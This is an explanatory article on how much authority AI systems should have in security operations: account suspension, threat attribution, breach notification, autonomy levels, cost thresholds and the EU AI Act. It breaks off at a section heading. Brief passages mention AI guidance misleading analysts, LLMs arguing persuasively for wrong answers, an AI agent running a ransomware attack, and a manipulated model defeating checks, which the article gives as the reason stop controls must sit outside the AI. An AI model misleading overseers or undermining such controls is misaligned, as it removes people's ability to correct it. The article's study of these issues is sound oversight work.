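# Human oversight of AI security decisions: account suspension, threat attribution and breach notification

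## How security decisions are made and where people take part

Human oversight of AI security decisions is the division of authority between people and machines when an organisation responds to a suspected cyberattack. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors the organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. An alert is a notice that some activity may be an attack. Software has produced alerts for decades, but AI models now also sort them, investigate them and, in some products, act on what they find, for instance by locking an account. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), based on a survey of 444 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, found that 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

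### One login, from log entry to report

Suppose an accountant signs in from Leeds at nine in the morning, and two hours later someone signs in to the same account from São Paulo. A log records the account, time, internet address and device for each sign-in. Neither entry looks odd alone, but Microsoft's login-protection service, Entra ID Protection, checks them together. According to Microsoft, its "atypical travel" detection compares the time between two sign-ins with the time the journey would take. It ignores obvious false leads, such as VPNs (connections that can make a user appear to be somewhere else) and places from which colleagues regularly sign in. For a new user, it learns what is normal over the first 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes sooner. The output is a risk level of low, medium or high, which reflects how confident Microsoft is that an outsider knows the user's credentials.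 This detection runs after the sign-in, so the person in São Paulo may already be reading the accountant's mail.

The risk level then goes to the SOC's central log system, or SIEM (security information and event management), which collects records from across the organisation and applies rules to them. For example, Elastic's *Entra ID Protection* rule turns a risky-user record into an alert. The rule's documentation lists common innocent causes, such as VPNs, the Tor anonymity network and frequent travel.

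An analyst then sees the alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a common division of staff: tier 1 does the initial triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for hidden intruders and does forensic work. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adds a tier 4 for policy, compliance and the highest-level decisions in a crisis. Many teams are too small to divide the work this way. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the most common size for a fully staffed security operations center (SOC) is 2 to 10 people, while 79% of SOCs run around the clock.

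Triage means deciding which alerts to close and which to investigate. The tier 1 analyst needs to know whether the accountant is travelling, and Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risk advises keeping a database of known travellers. Microsoft's service then offers the analyst a choice of verdicts, and the choice settles the case and also affects how the service handles later ones. "Confirm compromised" means that the detection was right. "Confirm safe" means that it was wrong and that the service should not treat similar sign-ins as risky in future. "Dismiss" means that the detection was right but the activity was harmless, such as an authorised test of the defences, and the service continues to evaluate similar sign-ins for risk.

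If the accountant is at her desk in Leeds, tier 2 takes over and checks whether the intruder forwarded mail, downloaded files or entered other systems. Some of the evidence comes from EDR (endpoint detection and response), software that records activity on individual computers. In the user study for *SherAgent* (2026), an AI tool that traces attacks back to their origin, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. Working out everything that happened in a successful attack takes far longer. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that it took an average of 53 days at the SOC of the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, based on the 28 attacks with usable dates.

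Containment, an action that limits an attack in progress, cannot wait for that. For the accountant, it means resetting her password or disabling her account; for an infected computer, it means disconnecting it from the network. SOCs script such steps in SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which runs a prepared playbook when an alert meets its conditions. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, an intruder got into a database server at 03:42 through a username that had no password. The first alert fired at 03:44. An analyst recognised the incident and cut the server off at 07:11, but by then the intruder had used it to try passwords over 5,164 connections to other machines. Meanwhile, a router that blocks suspicious addresses without human approval had stopped the intruder's scans of the centre's own network.

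NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, treats reporting and notification as part of incident response, alongside containment, so a report may come before the incident is over. The response also involves people outside the security operations centre (SOC). An organisation's leaders may have the authority to shut down a critical service, lawyers advise on legal duties, and public affairs staff deal with the media.

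### Degrees of human control

Either a person or a machine could decide at nearly every step in this sequence. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts within set limits while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and people learn of it afterwards or not at all.

Writers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to several traditions. The person's job is to prevent harm in aviation, to authorise the consequential action in debates on autonomous weapons, and to supply responses that train the model in machine learning. Mohsin and colleagues reserve "full" human-in-the-loop control for systems that only advise. *Data Governance for Generative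 and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a category, "over the loop", for a person who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate, and so notices harm to individuals late.

Research on automation in general offers a finer scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and places each on a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) divides the last two together into five levels for security work. In the table, the level 0 example comes from Mohsin and colleagues and the rest come from Ghanem.

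| Level | Who does what | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | A person acts; the machine may supply information | An analyst reads raw logs and blocks an internet address by hand |
| 1: advisory | The machine proposes; a person decides and acts | A model points to odd behaviour in an industrial control system, and a person interprets it |
| 2: approved autonomy (in the loop) | The machine prepares the action and executes it once a person approves | Isolating a live system that has no automatic way back |
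| 3: bounded autonomy (on the loop) | The machine acts within limits set in advance; a person can halt it and checks a sample afterwards | Blocking an internet address, with a block that expires by itself |
| 4: full autonomy (out of the loop) | The machine acts; people learn of it afterwards or not at all | Adding context to alerts and removing duplicates |

Ghanem argues that most disputes about "human oversight" are really about whether the speaker means level 2 or level 3. At level 2, the software locks the accountant out only if an analyst approves. At level 3, it locks her out without waiting for approval, and an analyst can restore her access afterward.

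### Suspension, attribution and notification

The choice of level matters most for consequential actions, which can seriously harm a person or organisation if they are wrong. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important factor in choosing the level, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. Three decisions in the accountant's case differ considerably in how easily they can be reversed.

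An organization suspends an account, locking the user out, when it suspects that an intruder has the credentials or that the user is the attacker. A mistaken suspension stops the user from working and affects anyone who depends on that work. If the account belongs to a piece of software, a whole service may stop. An administrator can usually restore access quickly, but the lost working time cannot be recovered. Leaving a stolen account open is also an error, because suspending it later does not undo any copying the intruder has already done.

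Threat attribution is a judgement about which group, organisation or state carried out an attack. While it is still a working guess inside the security operations centre (SOC), an analyst can drop it the next day. Once published, a wrong attribution harms the accused and discredits the accuser, and between states it can contribute to retaliation. The accuser can retract it, but that does not undo what others have already done because of the accusation.

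Breach notification means reporting a security breach to a regulator, investors or the people affected. Someone has to judge whether the facts trigger a duty to report, whom to tell, and how much to say while the investigation is still running. If the accountant's mailbox held payroll records, staying silent exposes her colleagues to fraud they might have guarded against and may break the law. An unnecessary notice alarms people and damages the organisation's reputation. The organisation can correct details in later reports, but it cannot take back the news or meet a deadline that has passed.

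### Why most flagged alerts are false alarms

People who review such decisions depend on what automated systems show them. These systems can classify harmless activity as an attack (a false positive) or an attack as harmless (a false negative). How often a flag is right depends on the detector and on the base rate, the share of all alerts that come from real attacks.

Take a SOC that receives 100,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or 10, come from real attacks. An AI model screens them. It catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, so on an average day it flags 9.9 attacks and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless events. The chance that a flagged alert is an attack is then

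9.9 / (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. A model that caught every attack would barely improve on this. For half of the flagged alerts to be real, the model would have to flag only about one harmless event in 10,000. The security researcher Stefan Axelsson established this arithmetic for intrusion detection more than two decades ago, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how maintainers quieten noisy detection rules, presents the later research on alert volume as a response to it.

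The 0.01% figure comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that 1,114 of 14.4 million network alerts between December 2020 and July 2022 related to real attacks. They studied one SOC, a nine-person team that guards a large research network with more than 17,000 active users, and they do not expect the figure to hold everywhere. They also defined attacks strictly, counting only successful compromises. Another 27% of the alerts came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, events that matched a rule correctly but had a legitimate explanation. They could not account for the remaining 24%. If failed attempts were counted as attacks, the detector in the example would be right about 97% of the time instead of 1%, so an accuracy figure for an AI product means little unless readers know how attacks were defined.

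A single incident can set off many alerts. The database break-in alone set off 1,101, which suggests that it accounts for nearly all of the 1,114. Network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks that the SOC investigated between 2018 and 2022, so reviewing how those alerts were judged would not have caught these attacks.

In the later part of the study, the SOC received about 25,000 alerts a day. Automatic blocking handled 45% of them, leaving about 13,800 for people. Surveys report much lower totals. The average organisation generates 4,330 alerts a day, and seven staff investigate 37% of them, according to a Ponemon Institute survey described in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day. Some organisations probably count every raw alert,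 while others count only those that reach an analyst's queue.

The labour involved is easier to estimate. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that handling 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take 750 hours, or nearly 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts without a break. Companies that sell AI security products paid for this paper and for both surveys, but the arithmetic is correct. At the same rate, the 1,010 flagged alerts in the example would take 21 analysts a full shift, and ten of those alerts would be attacks.

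Teams with fewer than 21 analysts take shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues attribute alert fatigue to the combination of sensitive detection rules and a limited number of people. Its signs, they write, are unexamined alerts, harmless events judged malicious, and accuracy that falls over the course of a shift. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming for the severe ones, or trusting the severity score that the tool assigned. Relying on the score is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough.

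People cannot review everything, and sources differ on which actions should still wait for human approval. Some argue that a person must approve consequential actions, because analysts provide what the SANS Institute paper calls contextual and ethical oversight, which AI lacks. Another position, which Ghanem sets out in detail, is that machines should act first when time is short, provided that an accountable person has set the limits and the organisation can reverse the actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that human approval often protects little, because people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention.

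## The case for requiring human approval

An organisation can require human approval for consequential actions and still automate much of its security work. Software can remove duplicate alerts, gather evidence and propose a response, as long as a person decides before the organisation suspends an account, names an attacker or reports a breach. Reviewing these proposals is a much smaller job than triaging alerts. If an AI system investigated a day's alerts and proposed 30 suspensions, an analyst who spent ten minutes on each would finish in five hours.

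In *When machines judge without knowing*, Patel and Weinbaum, a cybersecurity researcher and a privacy lawyer, argue that AI should support human judgement in security but never replace it. They see security decisions as organisational and ethical as well as technical. The arguments for requiring human approval concern context, ethics and accountability, and they justify different amounts of human involvement.

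### Facts missing from the data

Innocent and malicious activity can leave the same traces. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a security operations centre (SOC) manager whose organisation copies its data to backup storage every night. The SOC used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to assess activity. The model kept flagging the backups, which appeared in its records as large encrypted transfers outside working hours, a typical sign of data theft. It had no information about the backup schedule or the organisation's normal routine.

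Even a more capable model can't reliably tell an attack from routine activity if the data it receives doesn't distinguish them. If a backup on Monday and a theft on Tuesday produce records that match in every field the model receives, it has no grounds for treating them differently. Except by luck, it will either raise a false alarm on Monday or miss the theft on Tuesday. An analyst who knows the backup schedule can tell the two events apart.

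A model can also recognize a scheduled backup if it receives the schedule. About half of the people whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed blamed unreliable output on missing context, and one engineer attributed it to "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Better connections between systems would fix many such cases. A travel database would confirm the accountant's trip to São Paulo, and a maintenance calendar would explain a server that restarts at midnight. But another engineer said that many customers own security products that work badly together or that nobody has set up properly. Even with a complete schedule, someone or something still has to check where the data went, because an intruder who learns the schedule can steal data during the backup.

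Organisations also have good reasons to keep some facts out of a security tool. Lawyers working on a secret takeover may download thousands of documents over a weekend. An employee with a disability may dictate through assistive software, which enters text in bursts that look automated. A tool with access to every pending deal and health record could clear the resulting alerts, but it would also give intruders and curious colleagues a new place to look for secrets. One interview participant, who tests defences by attacking them, found that a badly configured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, gave access to every employee's salary.

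Other facts are known only to particular people. For example, the accountant's manager may have approved her trip by telephone an hour before she left. An AI system could ask the manager through a channel that the intruder does not control and act on the answer, so the manager would supply the missing fact without approving the suspension. An analyst does not always have the context that the software lacks. Ten of the 25 people interviewed worked in managed SOCs, which defend other companies' systems, and an analyst there may know nothing about a customer's takeover plans. The need for context is therefore a reason to consult someone who knows the organisation, but it is a reason to require an analyst's approval only when the analyst knows, or can find out, something that the system cannot.

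### Weighing harms to different people

Even with complete information, someone would still have to choose whose harm matters more. If an AI system detects suspicious activity on a hospital nurse's account during a night shift, suspending the account could delay treatment on her ward, but leaving it open could expose the records of thousands of patients elsewhere.

Let *p* be the probability that an intruder is using the account, *S* the harm from suspending it if there is no intruder, and *L* the harm from leaving it open if there is one. In this simplified version, suspension does less expected harm when

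*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S* / (*S* + *L*).

If the hospital considers a missed intruder nine times as bad as a mistaken suspension, it should suspend the account whenever *p*, the probability of an intruder, exceeds 10%. If it considers a mistaken suspension four times as bad as a missed intruder, the threshold rises to 80%. The same estimate of 40% therefore justifies suspension at the first threshold but not at the second. Logs help the hospital estimate *p*, but they cannot determine how a delayed treatment compares with a loss of privacy, or whether patients on one ward should bear a risk to protect patients elsewhere.

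One objection is that people can make these choices beforehand and write them into rules. The hospital could forbid software to suspend a clinical account during a shift, but allow it to block bulk downloads and have it call the duty manager. Doctors, lawyers and patient representatives could debate that rule for weeks, whereas an analyst at three in the morning may have minutes and nobody to consult. Rules also apply in the same way to similar cases, and outsiders can inspect them. Some SOCs already prepare their response playbooks this way. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that one person drafts a playbook and at least two must agree before the SOC releases it.

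This reply is convincing for situations that recur, but less so when following the rule would defeat its purpose. If the intruder starts using the nurse's account to spread ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, the ban on suspending the account endangers the patients it was meant to protect. Someone has to notice this and decide whether to set the rule aside.

Patel and Weinbaum make a stronger claim, that LLMs do not understand consequences or reason about values at all. That is harder to maintain now that AI systems can list the people a suspension would hurt and re-examine their own first conclusion, possibly with more care than a tired analyst. A better argument is that the hospital's leaders are responsible for its patients, and nobody has given a software supplier's model the right to decide which patients should bear a risk. On that argument, people must set the rules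 and deal with exceptions, but they need not approve every suspension that a sound rule already covers.

### Someone to answer for the decision

An accountant who loses a day's work to a mistaken suspension may want an explanation, a chance to object and someone who takes responsibility. A chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of an organisation's security, asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor is to blame if an LLM makes a mistake. The CISO added that customers whose files criminals have encrypted will not care about the technology, but "want accountability".

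AI systems can explain their conclusions, and several participants wanted reasons and sources so that they could check them, but one engineer warned that an LLM can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. Objections need to be heard by someone who has the power to reverse the decision and is willing to look beyond the original output. A manager can also lose a job over a decision, and a company can pay compensation, but software cannot bear such consequences.

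Human oversight does not always require approval in advance. For automatic suspensions that an administrator can undo in minutes, it may be enough to make a named manager accountable and give users a fast way to appeal. An appeal helps much less after a public accusation or a breach notice, so the argument for prior approval is stronger in those cases. Legal duties to report a breach also fall on the organisation, even if software drafted the notice.

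Requiring approval can make accountability worse. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) favour matching human control to risk, with people involved in medium- and high-risk decisions and monitoring the system when risk is low. But they also cite a warning from research on medical AI about a "moral crumple zone", in which people working with an opaque system take the blame for its failures. An analyst with thirty seconds, a one-line summary and a target for clearing the queue is in that position. Kandikatla and Radeljić say overseers need training, enough authority to do the job and the independence to challenge the AI's output. Without these, requiring approval mainly determines who is punished when a decision is wrong.

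### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, turns some of these demands into legal duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires such systems to have a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

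- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a person may be allowed to monitor the system and intervene when needed. The article requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article also calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's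 output, but awareness does not guarantee that they will resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes how responsibility for reducing this bias is divided unevenly between the providers that supply AI systems and the deployers that use them.

Most tools in a SOC probably fall outside these rules. One of the high-risk categories listed in Annex III covers AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as power or water supply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity from that category, because they have no direct role in preventing physical harm. Examples of excluded systems include an AI honeypot, which is a decoy that attracts attackers, and a system that helps to detect unauthorised access. According to the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*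 page, AI that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intruders is outside the category if it runs independently of the systems that control the grid, but AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about shutdowns or power distribution is inside it.

Security tools can still count as high-risk in other ways. The Act has separate rules for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, and Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that, under the draft guidance, these rules may apply to cybersecurity AI. Employment is another high-risk area, and DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says a tool that materially influences employment decisions may qualify even if a person makes the final decision. A system that looks for disloyal employees could therefore qualify if its findings lead to dismissals.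 The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

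### What practitioners report

Security practitioners mostly want AI to assist them while they make the decisions. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine engineers, three specialists who test defences by attacking them, and six managers. All had used LLMs. In sessions averaging 79 minutes, they proposed uses for LLMs, ranked them by impact and feasibility, sketched an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. They considered report writing feasible and incident analysis not yet feasible. In almost every interview, they gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, because an analyst who trusts a wrong answer may let an attack through. Most wanted models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. Because real attacks are rare, that preference would add to the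 false alarms that already exhaust analysts.

The participants disagreed about suspension. One analyst argued that delay is more dangerous than a mistake, since an administrator can unlock an account the next day. That is reasonable for many office workers but not for the nurse on a night shift. Another analyst considered automated responses too risky. The CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated parts of incident response, including triage of alerts about implausibly fast travel, like the one about the accountant.

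Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* reports similar findings from a larger survey, the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 IT and security professionals. In that survey, 78% of practitioners actively used AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from half the year before, and 63% reported significant shortcomings when it detected or responded to threats. AI guidance had misdirected two-thirds of them at least once in the past year, and 9% more than twenty times. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, said that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats or rank vulnerabilities, but far less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real or judge unusual behaviour, where the context it lacks matters most.

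This preference predates the current tools. *Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024) developed its theory from interviews with 27 security experts, mostly senior managers, instead of testing an existing one. The experts wanted people to remain responsible for communicating with stakeholders and bringing organisational context into final decisions. They found it hard to say how much autonomy AI should have, and weighed their trust in the tool, the type of task, the benefits and the risks. Practitioners still worry about context two years later, possibly because the problem remains, but possibly only because the opinion has persisted.

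Opinions cannot settle whether human approval prevents harm. The SANS figures on misdirection, for instance, do not include how often analysts consulted AI. An analyst who consults AI 20 times a day for 220 working days a year does so 4,400 times, and twenty misleading answers would be an error rate below 0.5%. The figures also omit errors that nobody noticed. Measuring how accurately AI judges alerts requires testing it on cases with known answers.

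Thurner and colleagues caution that their participants may have overstated how thoroughly they verify AI output. Nearly all participants recommended having models retrieve the organisation's own documents before answering, but only one reported doing it. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, LinkedIn and referrals, and most participants worked in Europe.

Respondents may also have a stake in the answer, since the questions concern their own jobs. Vendors have the opposite interest. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 55% of alerts are never investigated, according to a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI for investigating alerts. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment that would provide better evidence. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM, while researchers varied the reasons,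 sources and confidence levels it displayed.

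## The case for letting machines act first

Human approval takes time, and an experiment on how accurately analysts judge alerts would not measure that delay. An intruder can keep copying files while a request to suspend the account awaits an answer. Advocates of letting machines act first therefore want an accountable person to decide in advance what the software may do. The software then acts as soon as it detects the agreed signs, and someone checks the result afterwards. They argue that attacks now move faster than approval, that there are more alerts than people to review them, and that a reversible mistake does less harm than a completed intrusion.

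### Attack speed and approval time

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system they access to another. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells the Falcon security platform, put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. An intruder with a stolen login may not need to move to another system. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that phoned employees and tricked them into giving up access to their work accounts. In one case, the group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software and help with incidents, covers more than 750 incidents in its *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026). In the fastest, attackers took 72 minutes to get from first access to data theft, a quarter of the time a year earlier.

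People take longer than that to reach a decision. In a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts, the average alert waited 55 minutes before an analyst picked it up, and a thorough investigation took another 75 minutes. The average criminal intruder would have reached a second system before anyone opened the alert. The medians are lower, at 23 minutes for the wait and about 45 for the investigation, and analysts presumably open the most worrying alerts sooner.

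*Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) calls the delay between an alert and an authorised response "decision latency". Badlani and Bansal work in security at the software companies Figma and Webflow. Their main example is JadePuffer, a ransomware operation in which, according to the security company Sysdig, an AI agent carried out the whole attack. When one of its login attempts failed, the agent found a working alternative in 31 seconds.

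Most of these figures come from companies that sell faster defences, and the most striking ones are extremes. One widely quoted figure, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, concerns criminals who specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Google Cloud (2026) concludes that human-speed triage is obsolete. But the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so the 22 seconds measure how soon the second group gets in, and it may do no damage until much later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

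Across all of those investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days. Automatic containment can't help until something raises an alert. Palo Alto Networks also found that misconfigured systems or gaps in security coverage materially helped attackers in over 90% of its cases. Speed matters most in a smaller group of incidents, but that group includes account takeovers, where suspension is one of the main defences.

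An organisation could instead try to make approval faster. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a research system that takes a median of 6.3 seconds to detect a suspicious login, investigate it, recommend a response and obtain a person's approval. To match that in practice, someone would have to be at the screen already and would have only a few seconds to check anything.

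### More alerts than reviewers

If nobody reads an alert, requiring human approval delays the response without adding any human judgement. Vectra AI (2026), which sells network monitoring, surveyed 1,450 security practitioners and managers. Techzine reports that they received an average of 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 the year before, and left 63% unaddressed. Prophet Security found that a smaller share, 28%, went unaddressed, but 60% of its respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter. Forty percent had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts.

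CrowdStrike's own threat hunters work on a much larger scale. According to the *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, their systems produce more than 14 million leads a day, and the team sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 142,000 leads.

These numbers support automating triage more than automating containment. A person can still review the suspensions that the software proposes if somebody is on duty, but many teams can't guarantee this. In Prophet Security's survey, 18% of SOCs had fewer than five full-time analysts. Four analysts working 40 hours each can cover only 160 of the 168 hours in a week, even if they take no holidays and never share a shift. In a team of that size, a suspension that needs approval may have to wait until morning.

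### When acting first costs less

A successful attack can be extremely expensive and hard to recover from. TechRadar's *The ascent of autonomous attacks and the race to contain them* attributes a £485 million loss at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to an attack in 2025, although a company's overall loss is only a rough guide to what an attack cost. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backups as well as the original files, so that victims must either pay or rebuild their systems. By comparison, an administrator can usually unlock an account suspended by mistake in minutes.

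A simple rule compares these costs. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *L* the loss from waiting for a reviewer if the attack is real, and *C* the cost of a wrongful action until someone reverses it. The hospital's calculation in the case for human approval compared suspending an account with leaving it open. Here the alternative is to wait for a reviewer, so *L* covers only the extra damage the attacker does during the wait.

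| | The attack is real | There is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| Cost of acting at once | 0 | *C* |
| Cost of waiting for a person | *L* | 0 |

As in the hospital's calculation, acting at once is better when waiting has the higher expected cost:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose that waiting would cost £200,000 (*L*) if an intruder controlled an ordinary employee's account, and that locking the employee out by mistake would cost £2,000 (*C*) in lost work and support time. The threshold is 2,000 / 202,000, or about 1%. Mistakenly locking out a hospital clinician might delay treatment, so suppose *C* is £500,000 and *L* stays the same. The threshold is then 500,000 / 700,000, or about 71%.

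At a 10% chance of attack, the expected cost of waiting is £20,000 in both cases, while the expected cost of acting at once is £1,800 for the employee and £450,000 for the clinician. Some alerts fall below even the employee's threshold. In the earlier base-rate example, an alert had just under a 1% chance of being real, so suspending an account on every such alert would cost about as much as it saved.

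The rule has the same form as one Pauker and Kassirer developed for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. In the version given in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *C* gives *C* / (*C* + *L*). *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

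Faster human review raises the threshold. If hiring a night shift cut the loss from waiting to £20,000, the threshold for the ordinary employee would rise from 1% to about 9%. If waiting caused no loss, there would be no reason to let the machine act first.

Software can also take a milder step than suspending the account. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), a simulated defender takes the least disruptive measure first and cuts off all outside access only as a last resort. For the clinician, blocking bulk downloads might cost £5,000 if there was no attack, and might prevent half of the £200,000 loss if there was one. Blocking is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 5,000 / 105,000, or about 5%. The software could block downloads immediately and leave the decision to suspend the account to a person.

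### What the rule assumes

The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of alerts rated at 10% should turn out to be real attacks. This is hard to check near the employee's threshold. If 1,000 alerts each have a 1% chance of being real, about ten will be, but luck could easily make it six or fourteen. Overconfidence is more expensive near the clinician's threshold. If a model's estimate is 80% when the true probability is 40%, the software will suspend the account at an expected cost of £300,000, when the expected cost of waiting was £80,000.

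The rule also requires someone to measure the harms. *ADAPTD* (2026), a model of defence against prolonged intrusions, includes the costs of the compromise, of reconfiguring the network, of disrupting the business, and of "false eviction" (expelling an attacker who isn't there). *Survivor* (2019), a system that selects responses to intrusions, uses labels such as "low" and "high" instead of sums of money. Its designers assumed that organisations would lack the accurate asset values and records of past intrusions that monetary estimates require.

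Rough figures may be good enough for the ordinary employee. If the true *C* is twice its estimate and the true *L* is half its estimate, her threshold is still only about 4%. The clinician's threshold is more sensitive, rising from 56% to 83% as *C* goes from half its estimate to double.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would have decided correctly. If a tired analyst would dismiss one real attack in five, and each dismissed attack would cost another £1 million, waiting costs an average of £400,000 per real attack and the clinician's threshold falls from 71% to 56%. But people also have to correct the machine's mistakes. If the analyst tends to leave automatic suspensions in place, a wrongly suspended user stays locked out for longer, and *C* rises as well.

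### How bounded autonomy works

Ghanem recommends bounded autonomy (level 3 on his scale) when a decision must be made faster than a competent person could review it, provided that the organisation can reverse the action or independently check that it was right. A company might apply this to suspected account takeovers as follows.

The company draws up a list of permitted actions, which Ghanem calls an "action envelope". The list might allow software to sign a user out, require a new password, or suspend an account for up to four hours. A named manager approves the list and is responsible for the results, and the software can't change it. Ghanem would require a person's approval for any other action, even if it's urgent, so the company accepts that it will sometimes respond too late.

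The manager then limits the scope of each action. For example, the software may suspend no more than 20 accounts an hour. It may not act on protected accounts, such as those of clinicians on shift or of the administrators who would have to undo its mistakes. Badlani and Bansal likewise leave the revoking of privileged accounts' credentials to people.

A stop control lets a supervisor halt all automatic suspensions at once. Ghanem argues that it must work independently of the AI, because an attacker who has manipulated the model may have compromised every check that relies on it. He also wants organisations to rehearse using the control and record how long it takes.

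Each action expires automatically unless a person renews it. This works well for a blocked internet address, since a forgotten block could otherwise turn customers away for months. It is riskier for a stolen account, because if nobody has reviewed the case, the intruder could get back in when the suspension ends. A safer design would restore access only after the owner proves her identity and changes her password.

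When software acts first, people audit a sample of its actions later. Ghanem predicts that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than having someone approve each one. He describes what would refute this hypothesis but has not tested it. An audit can stop a mistake from recurring, but it comes too late for the first people affected.

Badlani and Bansal would introduce this kind of autonomy gradually, one type of alert at a time. The software starts in "shadow mode", recommending actions without taking them, and the team compares these recommendations with its own decisions. The software may act on a type of alert only once its accuracy on that type passes a preset threshold. Badlani and Bansal also want analysts to keep handling some routine alerts so they can still judge the software's work.

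Organisations have been cautious so far. In Prophet Security's survey, 30% let AI carry out low-risk actions, and another 13% also allowed medium-risk ones. None let it act entirely without supervision. Microsoft, one of the large suppliers, already offers automatic account disabling.

### Why reversibility matters more than severity

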